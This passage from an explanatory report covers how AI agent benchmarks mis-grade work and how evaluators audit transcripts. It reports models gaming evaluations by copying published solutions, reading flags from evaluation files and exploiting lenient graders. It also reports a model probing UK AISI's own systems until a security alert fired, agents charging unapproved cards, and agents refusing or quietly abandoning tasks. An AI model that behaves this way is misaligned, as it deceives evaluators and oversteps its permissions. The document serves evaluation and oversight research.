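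In CVE-Bench, agents attack deliberately vulnerable web applications. One type of attack uses a SLEEP command to make a database pause, then measures the delay. The grader searched the database log for that command, so a query containing it passed even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. The researchers found a second fault because agents kept passing the check for another type of attack in trial runs. The task was to make the attacked application contact a target server, but the agents could contact the server directly. Blocking the direct route lowered success rates by 10 points.

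The checklist also exposed false fails. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the checks looked for page elements that had since changed on the live websites. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the largest possible drop, since 13 of 46 is 28%, and it assumes the agent would have solved all 13 tasks.

### Typed answers and network records in WebArena Verified

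WebArena Verified, a 2025 revision of the benchmark, is meant to reduce errors in both directions. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes replacing the model grader with exact matching that accounts for data type. This works only if agents know which format to use, so the tasks now specify it. One task asks for the monthly number of successful orders from May to December 2022, as a list of entries with "month" and "count" fields. A program can then compare the months and counts directly.

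Some questions were too open for this approach, so the developers rewrote them. For example, they replaced "What are the main criticisms of this product?" with a request to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new question has one checkable answer, so it can be graded more reliably, but it is easier and no longer tests whether an agent can recognise and summarise criticism.

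WebArena Verified also inspects the network traffic between the browser and the websites. If an agent reports that it changed an order, the traffic record can show whether the browser sent that change. Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) used WebArena Verified to test their own agent in *Environment Maps*. In preliminary experiments, they compared WebArena Verified with separate checks for each task, like those in the original WebArena. The separate checks wrongly passed some attempts with badly formatted or invented answers, which the network records exposed. Feng and colleagues don't report how many.

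### The creation and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have been harder to repair. By 2024, OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was failing correct patches. One task involved a function in the scikit-learn library that ignored its `copy` option. To pass, a patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the issues as too vague and 61.1% of the tests as unfair, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the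 remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed many impossible tasks.

The screening focused on tests that fail correct patches. Reviewers had no rating scale for tests that might accept incorrect patches, only a text box for other problems. Zhu and colleagues cite a later study in which agents passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks with incorrect patches.

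In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models' limits or faults in the tasks explained the slow progress. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

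In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name failed before any test could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one task described only one of the three bugs that a developer had fixed in a single change, but its tests checked all three.

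The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could fairly pass those 82, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models were already close to that score.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. Unfair tests are less likely to reject correct solutions from a model that remembers the original fix than from an equally skilled model that doesn't, so contamination can change the ranking.

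### Audits of the successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks but also takes them from the history of software projects. It withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review, AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher, who made the final decision, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In another, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so both totals could be too low.

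The best score had reached 80.3%, but by these counts only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 8 to 14 points of its score. One likely reason is that some tests check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%.

Other audits reach different conclusions about which error is more common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined 100 random tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

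An audit by Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, found more false fails. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted 8.5% of the patches it judged wrong and rejected 24% of those it judged correct. These rates can't apply to the best models across the whole public set, because an agent that always wrote correct patches would then score only 76%, and the best models score higher. The tests for those 30 tasks may have been worse than average, or the judge may have accepted too many wrong patches.

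### Patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

Even fair and thorough tests check only how the code behaves, while the people who run a software project also care about documentation, style and ease of maintenance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared the two standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

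In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), patches were reviewed by four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches written by five models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and weren't told which patches came from models.

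The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 percentage points lower than their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed the tests.

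Some of the rejected patches were false passes, because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code and the tests should have caught them. Others worked but were badly written, which matters only if the score is supposed to show that a project could use the patch. The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Human contributors usually revise their patches after feedback, but the models had no chance to, so the comparison was stricter than real work in this respect. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

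METR found few false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have merged a patch for only one issue. OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. METR also counted a false fail only if a maintainer would merge the patch, which is a higher standard than working code. With so few cases, one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%.

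Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a newer benchmark that grades code by maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what their own projects would accept. The graders combine unit tests with rubrics. Cognition, which makes coding agents, reports a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

### Errors that stronger agents bring to light

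A benchmark's faults can stay hidden until agents improve, as they did in CORE-Bench. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's developers, reports that replacing their scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. Corrections to the grading and tasks added another 17 points, bringing the score to 95%.

The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run's result should usually fall. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval was a single value, so an answer that differed only in its last decimal places failed. Other tasks were vague and had several valid interpretations. The developers re-examined Opus 4.5's failures, marked eight as correct, and removed one task because its dataset was no longer online.

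When the developers built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, which meant that few attempts got far enough to reveal these faults. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid methods that the developers had not expected. They regraded its answers by hand, so a fair comparison would require regrading other agents' answers the same way.

A grader can also penalise an agent for following instructions. Anthropic describes several METR tasks where the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. If the target were 0.90, an agent that stopped at exactly 0.90 would fail, but one that continued to 0.91 would pass. Claude models that followed the instruction therefore received less credit than models that disregarded it.

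Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a better solution than the expected one. This kind of scoring error is harder to prevent. Zhu and colleagues advise including every successful final state in the stored goal, but designers can't list solutions they haven't thought of. Somebody has to read the failures of strong agents and decide whether the goal needs to change.

### Testing a grader before testing agents

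Evaluators can find many of these faults before running any agents by giving the grader work whose correct verdict they already know.

| Work given to the grader | Right verdict | A fault it could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A reference solution, run in the real environment | Pass | OSWorld's battery task, which nobody could complete |
| No work at all | Fail, unless nothing should change | τ-bench's passes for an agent that does nothing |
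| A correct solution that uses another method | Pass | The SWE-bench test that required the name `get_annotation` |
| A plausible but incomplete solution | Fail | The SWE-Bench Pro tests that never tried to register without an email address |
| A reply that contains every possible answer | Fail | τ-bench's passes for an agent that copies out the database |

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, because it proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct solution. Every SWE-bench task has a reference solution, the original fix, yet many of the tests reject other correct patches. A better way to check that the grading is fair is to test it on a second solution, written by someone who has seen only the task description.

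The do-nothing test needs some interpretation, because some tasks should leave the database unchanged. For those tasks, the grader needs more evidence, such as a message telling the customer why the request is impossible. Evaluators can also publish the do-nothing score next to the agents' scores, so readers know how much of a score an agent could get by doing nothing.

Pass rates can also point to broken tasks. Anthropic says that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. In CVE-Bench, a fault showed up as a task that agents always passed. Another useful check is whether two experts, given only the task description, would reach the same verdict. An audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that required agents to write a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the tests checked only one location.

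After agents have run, evaluators should re-examine a random sample of both passes and fails, because they need the passes to find lenient tests and the fails to find unfair ones. If an agent used a screen, the records need to include screenshots, because the two models missed many checker errors without them.

Other researchers can act on an audit only if they know which tasks were faulty. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions about both coding benchmarks but not its labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard score come with audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, contamination checks, and a second score on the cleanest part of the benchmark.

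## Reading transcripts to find what the final state hides

To audit a recorded verdict, someone has to read what the agent did. The transcript can show steps that leave no trace in the final state, such as a search for the answer or a change the agent later reversed.

### What a reader looks for

Anthropic doesn't take an evaluation's score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. If an attempt failed, the reader asks whether the fail was fair, meaning it is clear what the agent got wrong. The audit of 150 recorded failures in the previous section found faulty checks and broken tasks this way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of failure that a score hides. Tool-use errors can account for more than half of an agent's failed tasks, and harnesses often record a refusal as an ordinary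 fail. On τ-bench's airline tasks, errors and ambiguities had understated leading agents' pass^5, their rate of succeeding in all five attempts, by nearly 50%.

A benchmark's instructions can also make an agent fail. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld a correct answer it had found because it wasn't sure it had enough evidence.

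Some agents in the leaderboard's runs looked up the benchmark's published answers instead of doing the work that the task was meant to test. Their final answers were right, so any comparison with the stored answers would have passed them.

People who read transcripts also look for forbidden or harmful steps, in both failed and successful attempts. In the leaderboard's flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. A good state check would give such an attempt a zero, the same score as an attempt that booked nothing. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) describes a more serious case that would count only as another failed attempt in a pass rate. A configuration mistake had made a security task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to get into UK AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

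### A procedure for reading by hand

Which transcripts reviewers should read depends on what they want to learn. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, so Kirgis and colleagues advise focusing on not missing any cases. To estimate how often it happens, reviewers need a sample whose selection they can explain.

A small random sample often misses rare behaviour. If 1% of attempts contain a violation, 50 random transcripts will include none 61% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that chance to 5%. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests adding transcripts that are more likely to reveal a problem. These include passes that took suspiciously few steps, attempts that hit a limit or a tool error, tasks whose results varied widely between runs, and easy tasks failed by a model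 that solved harder ones.

Reviewers then have to correct for that choice. Suppose a keyword search flags 100 of 1,000 attempts. Reviewers read all 100 and find 40 violations, then read a random 90 of the other 900 and find 2. That suggests about 20 violations among the 900, so the estimated total is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Dividing the 42 violations found by the 190 transcripts read would wrongly give 22%.

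Before the main reading, reviewers go through some transcripts and write a codebook, a list of labels with a rule and examples for each. A codebook for an agent that books flights and answers travel questions might include these entries:

| Label | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair fail | The agent made the right booking and the grader rejected a spelling | The agent repeated the same failed search until it ran out of steps |
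| Unearned pass | The agent copied the answer from a published solution | The agent read the airline's public help pages |
| Forbidden step | The agent charged a card the customer had not approved, even if it refunded the charge | The agent asked the customer which card to use |
| Unclear | The transcript does not show whether the customer agreed | The reader finds the transcript tedious to follow |

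Two people then label each transcript without seeing each other's labels. Dubois and colleagues add that readers should not know what any automatic tool decided or what result the researchers expect. It also helps to hide the official verdict until the readers have judged whether the agent did the task.

The share of transcripts on which two readers agree can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose they read 100 transcripts and both flag the same 12, while one flags 5 more and the other 3 more. They agree on 92, and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.70. Now suppose each reader flags only 4 transcripts, and none of them are the same. They still agree on 92, but κ is −0.04, no better than chance.

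Finally, the readers discuss their disagreements or hand them to a third person, a step called adjudication. Many disagreements come from an unclear rule, so the readers may have to rewrite the codebook and relabel the affected transcripts. They should report κ from before adjudication, because adjudication is meant to resolve the disagreements.

Reading transcripts takes a lot of time. The 1,518 attempts in the largest study below contain about 168,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 470 hours to read them, and the procedure calls for two readers. Anthropic also warns that readers get tired, cover the material unevenly and tend to produce impressions rather than measurements.

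Someone reading a transcript sees only what the harness recorded. A model that remembers a solution from its training may write it down without taking any suspicious step. UK AISI also found that models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the action in question. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Readers therefore have to judge the actions and treat the agent's explanations as weak evidence.

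### How many passes were unearned

The most detailed count comes from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret string called a flag. The grader checks only the flag, so it can't distinguish an agent that broke in from one that found the flag somewhere else.

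Each model tried each task once under each of three sets of instructions, making 1,518 attempts in all. Another language model acted as reviewer and read every transcript, while a program searched for patterns the reviewer might have missed. The reviewer then reconsidered the cases where its findings differed from the program's, and a person settled any that were still unresolved. The program was necessary because the reviewer often overlooked evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had 111.

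When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%. In 78 of those passes (37.1%), the reviewers found that the agent had looked for a published solution or searched the evaluation's own files. If these don't count as passes, the pass rate falls to 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never cheated, and it passed no tasks.

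The 26.1% average clean rate understates what the models could do, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to do the work. With no instruction against shortcuts, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them cleanly. When told not to look up solutions or read the flag from the evaluation's files, it passed 20, all cleanly. The average clean rate rose to 36.0% with this instruction and was 34.4% with a sterner one. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of one model can differ by about four tasks by chance, so small differences between models mean little, but Opus 4.8's rise from 8 to 20 clean passes is much larger than that.

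Earlier audits of Cybench found far fewer cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one in late 2025, and a study called Meerkat followed in April 2026.

| Audit | What counted | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Passes that used a solution found online, each confirmed by a person | 4 | About 0.3% of attempts |
| Meerkat | Passes that relied on a published solution or altered tests | 16 | 3.4% of 464 passes |
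| Kouremetis and colleagues | Passes with any sign of cheating | 78 | 37.1% of 210 passes |

Part of the gap arises because CAISI's rate is a share of all attempts, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's rate is 15%, still about 50 times as high. The counting rules also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a web search if it named the challenge or the competition, whether or not it found a solution. Some of the 78 passes may therefore have succeeded without help from the search, so 37.1% is best read as the share of passes with a violation, not the share that depended on one.

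The models and tools had also changed. CAISI found successful cases only for o3 and GPT-5, among the newest models it tested, and those agents had to reach the web through general programming tools. Dreadnode tested newer models and gave them a dedicated search tool. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That doesn't explain CAISI's low count, because CAISI reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) that its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags or solutions. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

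Audits that examine only passes miss failed attempts to cheat. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, agents cheated in 167 attempts and failed 89 of them. CAISI also found that unsuccessful cheating attempts were much more common than successful ones. In one of its tests, all 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Every model UK AISI checked in its own security tasks tried to cheat at times, with no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitoring model may miss cases.

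Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. In the runs without an instruction, Kouremetis and colleagues found that the 21 models that cheated did so on 13.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 65.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) of tasks. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 tasks, but Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its passes and GPT-5.5 in only 4. Applying the same correction to every model's score would therefore give badly wrong results.

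Unearned passes also occur outside security. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, call an evaluation's protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to score well. They used a detector based on GPT-5.5 to examine 2,385 attempts at 15 benchmarks. The detector normally flagged an attempt only if the records showed that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it and that the result received credit. An attempt was not flagged if the agent opened a hidden file but did not use its contents. The detector also flagged scoring faults that needed no effort from the agent, such as full marks for an empty submission.

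On Frontier Science, 67.0% of 494 passing attempts were flagged. In most of these, the agent found the paper behind the question and copied its solution instead of deriving one. On AutoLab, 24 of 36 attempts were flagged, and elsewhere the share ranged from 0% to 21.7%. Five of the sets contained only attempts that already looked suspicious, so their rates are poor estimates for the whole benchmark. Frontier Science accounted for 331 of the 431 flagged attempts, so an overall average is uninformative.

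Shao and colleagues checked the detector against 53 Frontier Science attempts that people had labelled. It found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations. In the other three attempts, the model had apparently remembered the solution. The detector missed more copied solutions than it wrongly flagged genuine ones, so the 67.0% figure may be too low. Attempts that closely matched the source paper scored 0.85 out of 1 on average, and the rest averaged 0.40.

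### Experts, rules and models on the same web attempts

Researchers can also use human readings of transcripts to test other graders. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four models at tasks from five web benchmarks. Six experts read the screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning. For each attempt, they judged whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated actions without making progress.

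A second expert labelled one model's WebArena attempts, and the two experts agreed on whether an attempt had succeeded in 89.3% of cases. If each judged about 42% of the attempts successful, Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.78. The experts discussed ambiguous attempts until they agreed on a label.

The benchmarks' own rules were strict. When they passed an attempt, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but they passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. The false-fail rate, b in the opening section, was therefore 44%. In one WebArena task, an agent had to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It gave the right park in a full sentence and failed because the rule required the name alone.

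Model graders made the opposite error. The best of them, based on GPT-4o, passed 83.1% of the successful attempts, but 30% of the attempts it passed had failed. The table shows how this affected the success rates on WebArena.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
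| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders, despite their opposite biases, scored GPT-4o slightly lower.

The model graders often accepted the agent's account of what it had done. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right product, and the grader accepted this. In another task, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the grader labeled it as purchased.

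They were much worse at noticing side effects. A grader based on GPT-4o mini flagged 71% of the attempts that the experts had marked as having side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A tool that screens transcripts for forbidden steps still needs to be tested on that task, because good performance at judging success doesn't carry over to it.

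### Software that helps with the reading

Most large reviews now use language models to decide which transcripts people should read. The research organisation Transluce introduced a tool for this called Docent in *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, noting that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Transluce's *Analysis Overview*, users can run ordinary database queries, such as the average score by model, or have Docent group attempts by how they failed.

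To measure how common a behaviour is, the user describes it in plain words and Docent turns the description into a rubric. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that this is hard because people disagree about what counts as, for example, flattering a user. The rubric is therefore a draft for experts to correct. Docent asks the user about ambiguous points and proposes changes to the wording if the user marks verdicts as wrong, which produces a rubric much like the codebook that human readers would write.

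The Holistic Agent Leaderboard used Docent on four of its nine benchmarks. Besides the copied answers and wrong credit cards, the researchers found a fault in their own setup: a scaffold for τ-bench had leaked data, giving the agent information it should not have had. The scores had not revealed the leak, so the researchers found it only after paying for the runs and had to drop that scaffold's results.

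Inspect Scout is an open-source library for analysing logs from Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation harness. Users search the logs with scanners they write, which can be simple text searches or prompts for a language model. Dubois and colleagues illustrate it with Cybench runs on which models had scored unexpectedly low. They read some of the transcripts and found that agents were declining steps as too dangerous or quietly giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed many, because the models phrased them in different ways.

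They then wrote a scanner that gave each transcript one of four labels, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. It read whole transcripts because a model may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the security task instead of grading it, so the prompt had to clearly mark where the transcript began and ended.

CAISI built a similar system, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three language models read each transcript along with a rubric, the original score and the intended solution. Each rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages, and CAISI reports cases where the average confidence is at least 5. Supplying the intended solution made the reviewers noticeably more reliable. Without it, they often mistook an ordinary solution for a shortcut, because the challenges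 hide their flags in many different ways.

People then have to check the scanner's results against their own labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts from every category the scanner uses, from passes and fails, and from cases where it was unsure. The sample must include transcripts the scanner did not flag, or nobody can tell how many violations it missed. One careful reader is enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but questions of judgement need several.

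The evaluator uses the labels to calculate precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner found. The check has to use transcripts that were not used to develop the scanner's prompt, or the results will look too good. The evaluator has to repeat the check when the scanner's model changes, since the new model may apply the same rubric differently. CAISI stores its human labels so that it can reuse them for these repeat checks.

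### Grading the route or only the result

Anthropic tried grading an agent's steps directly by checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, and found this too rigid because agents regularly found valid solutions that nobody had foreseen. Such a test wrongly fails those solutions, and more capable agents probably find more of them.

Grading only the result has the opposite fault, as the 78 passes in Dreadnode's study show. Kirgis and colleagues consider three defences of grading this way. The first is that better benchmarks would remove the shortcuts, to which they reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut and stronger agents will find new ones. The second is that results are what users care about. But an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considers it, and the difference matters for safety. The third is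 that reading transcripts introduces its own errors. They accept this, but argue that an imperfect reading still yields information that no result contains, and costs far less than running more evaluations.

A workable compromise is to grade the result and screen the transcript for violations, letting the agent take any route that breaks no stated rule. Anthropic's example refund task comes close to this. It checks that the ticket and the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the refund was $100 or less.

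Rules must be clear before anyone can enforce them. CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up further details of a vulnerability on the internet, but CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow this download, forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability, and state that an attempt will fail if it reaches the goal by another kind of attack. Clearer rules like these also led to fewer false alarms from CAISI's transcript reviewers.

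Evaluators must still decide how to score a pass that broke a rule. CAISI suggests discarding such attempts if they are rare and failing them automatically if they are common. If 40 of 100 attempts pass and 10 of those broke a rule, failing the 10 gives a score of 30%, while discarding them gives 30 out of 90, or 33%. Failing them treats the agent as unable to do the task, which was wrong for many of Opus 4.8's attempts. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. Publishing the raw pass rate next to the clean one, as Kouremetis and colleagues recommend, lets readers see how much this choice affects the score.

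Automatically failing every flagged attempt is risky when violations are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 passes broke a rule, and a screen catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 5% of clean passes. It would flag 27 of the 30 violations and about 49 of the 970 clean passes, so failing every flagged attempt would remove more clean passes than violations. A person needs to confirm the flags, which here means reading about 76 transcripts instead of 1,000.

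Some unearned passes break no rules. Shao and colleagues point out that searching the web or reusing a saved result can be permissible and still replace the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The remedy is to change the task or the environment and run the task again. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access. In its security evaluations, agents can install software but can visit only sites on an approved list.

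## Verifiers written by models and judges that inspect the environment

A state check usually works for only one task, so a benchmark of a thousand tasks needs a thousand checks. OSWorld's developers spent about two hours on each check, and tasks collected from real use come with none. Researchers have tried three ways of giving this work to language models.

| Approach | What the model receives | What it produces |
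|---|---|---|
| Judge with tools | The task, the transcript and access to the environment after the attempt | A verdict on that attempt |
| Generated verifier | The task and the starting environment, before any attempt exists | A program that grades every later attempt |
| Inferred state | A written scenario and the agent's tool calls | A description of the state, which a model then judges |

### Judges with access to the environment

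A judge with tools can query the airline's database instead of relying on the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such access helps, using 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks. Of the tasks, 61 require web research, 42 involve files or databases, and 52 involve editing presentations, documents or spreadsheets. For all but the research tasks, the researchers replayed each attempt's recorded actions to rebuild its final environment for the judge to inspect.

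Tools raised the F1 of GPT-5 mini from 0.590 to 0.724 and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.645 to 0.773. The gains were largest for presentations, at 31 and 25 points, probably because a judge can tell little about the finished slides from a list of mouse clicks. They were smallest for databases, at 2 and 6 points.

Only DeepSeek V3.2 with tools consistently beat the best judges without them, although Shi and colleagues claim this for their judges with tools in general. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.75 from the transcript alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools. On the database tasks, where about half the attempts succeeded, GPT-5 mini with tools scored 0.673. A judge that passes every attempt would score about 0.67 on such tasks, so this result is little evidence of skill.

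More rounds of tool use improved DeepSeek V3.2's verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 0.760 with medium reasoning effort and 0.738 with high effort. A judge with tools has to run again for every attempt and needs the final environment or a faithful copy of it.

### Writing the check before any attempt exists

A program costs little to run once someone has written it, but its author has to anticipate attempts that nobody has made yet. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe a system that gives this job to a coding agent. The agent sees the task and the starting environment. It does not see a reference solution, the official tests or any attempts. For a τ²-bench task, it receives the customer's scenario, the task's purpose, the list of tools and the starting database, and has to write a function with this interface:

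```
def judge(messages, db_before, db_after):
    # inspect the conversation and the two databases
    return True or False
```

For Terminal-Bench, the agent writes a script that runs in the container an attempt leaves behind. For SWE-bench Verified, it writes tests.

Veritas gives the coding agent a list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, with a rule that the database overrides anything said in the conversation. It also provides a searchable library of rules from fields such as finance and air travel, and nine principles, such as not requiring an exact match unless the task does.

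To test the verifiers, the researchers ran them and the official checks on the same attempts and measured their agreement with Cohen's κ, counting a missing verdict as wrong. The table compares Veritas with seven ordinary coding agents, all using the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Veritas | Best ordinary agent | Worst ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
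| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Two runs of the same configuration on τ²-bench differed by as much as 0.08, so Veritas's lead over the best ordinary agent could be chance. The ordinary agents differed from each other by much more than that, even though they used the same model. Some of the weakest often failed to deliver a working verifier. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the researchers could compare Veritas with OpenAI's own coding agent on three of these benchmarks, and OpenAI's agent scored higher on all three.

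Most of the wrong verdicts were rejections of correct work. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of environments where no work had been done, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

A τ²-bench airline task shows how a verifier can become too strict. A silver member books a basic-economy flight and asks to use all her free baggage allowance. The airline's policy gives her one bag, but the agent writing the verifier can't see it. Claude Code, one of the ordinary agents, looked through the basic-economy reservations, found none with bags, and wrote a check that required zero. The check rejected a correct booking with one bag, because the database showed what earlier customers had booked, not what the airline allowed. With Veritas's library, the same agent found a rule from another task that gave silver members two bags in economy. It guessed that basic economy allowed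 one fewer, which happened to be right.

### Verifiers that reject everything

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in 19 models in *VerifierBench*. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas, so the two studies are not fully independent. Each model wrote verifiers for 222 tasks from six benchmarks, and the researchers ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases. The cases included 1,566 valid solutions, some of them unusual, and 3,427 invalid ones, 798 of which were attempts to trick the grader.

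The score is the percentage of valid cases accepted plus the percentage of invalid cases rejected, minus 100. In the opening section's notation, this is 100 × (1 − a − b), where 1 − a − b is the factor by which grading errors shrink the differences between agents. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

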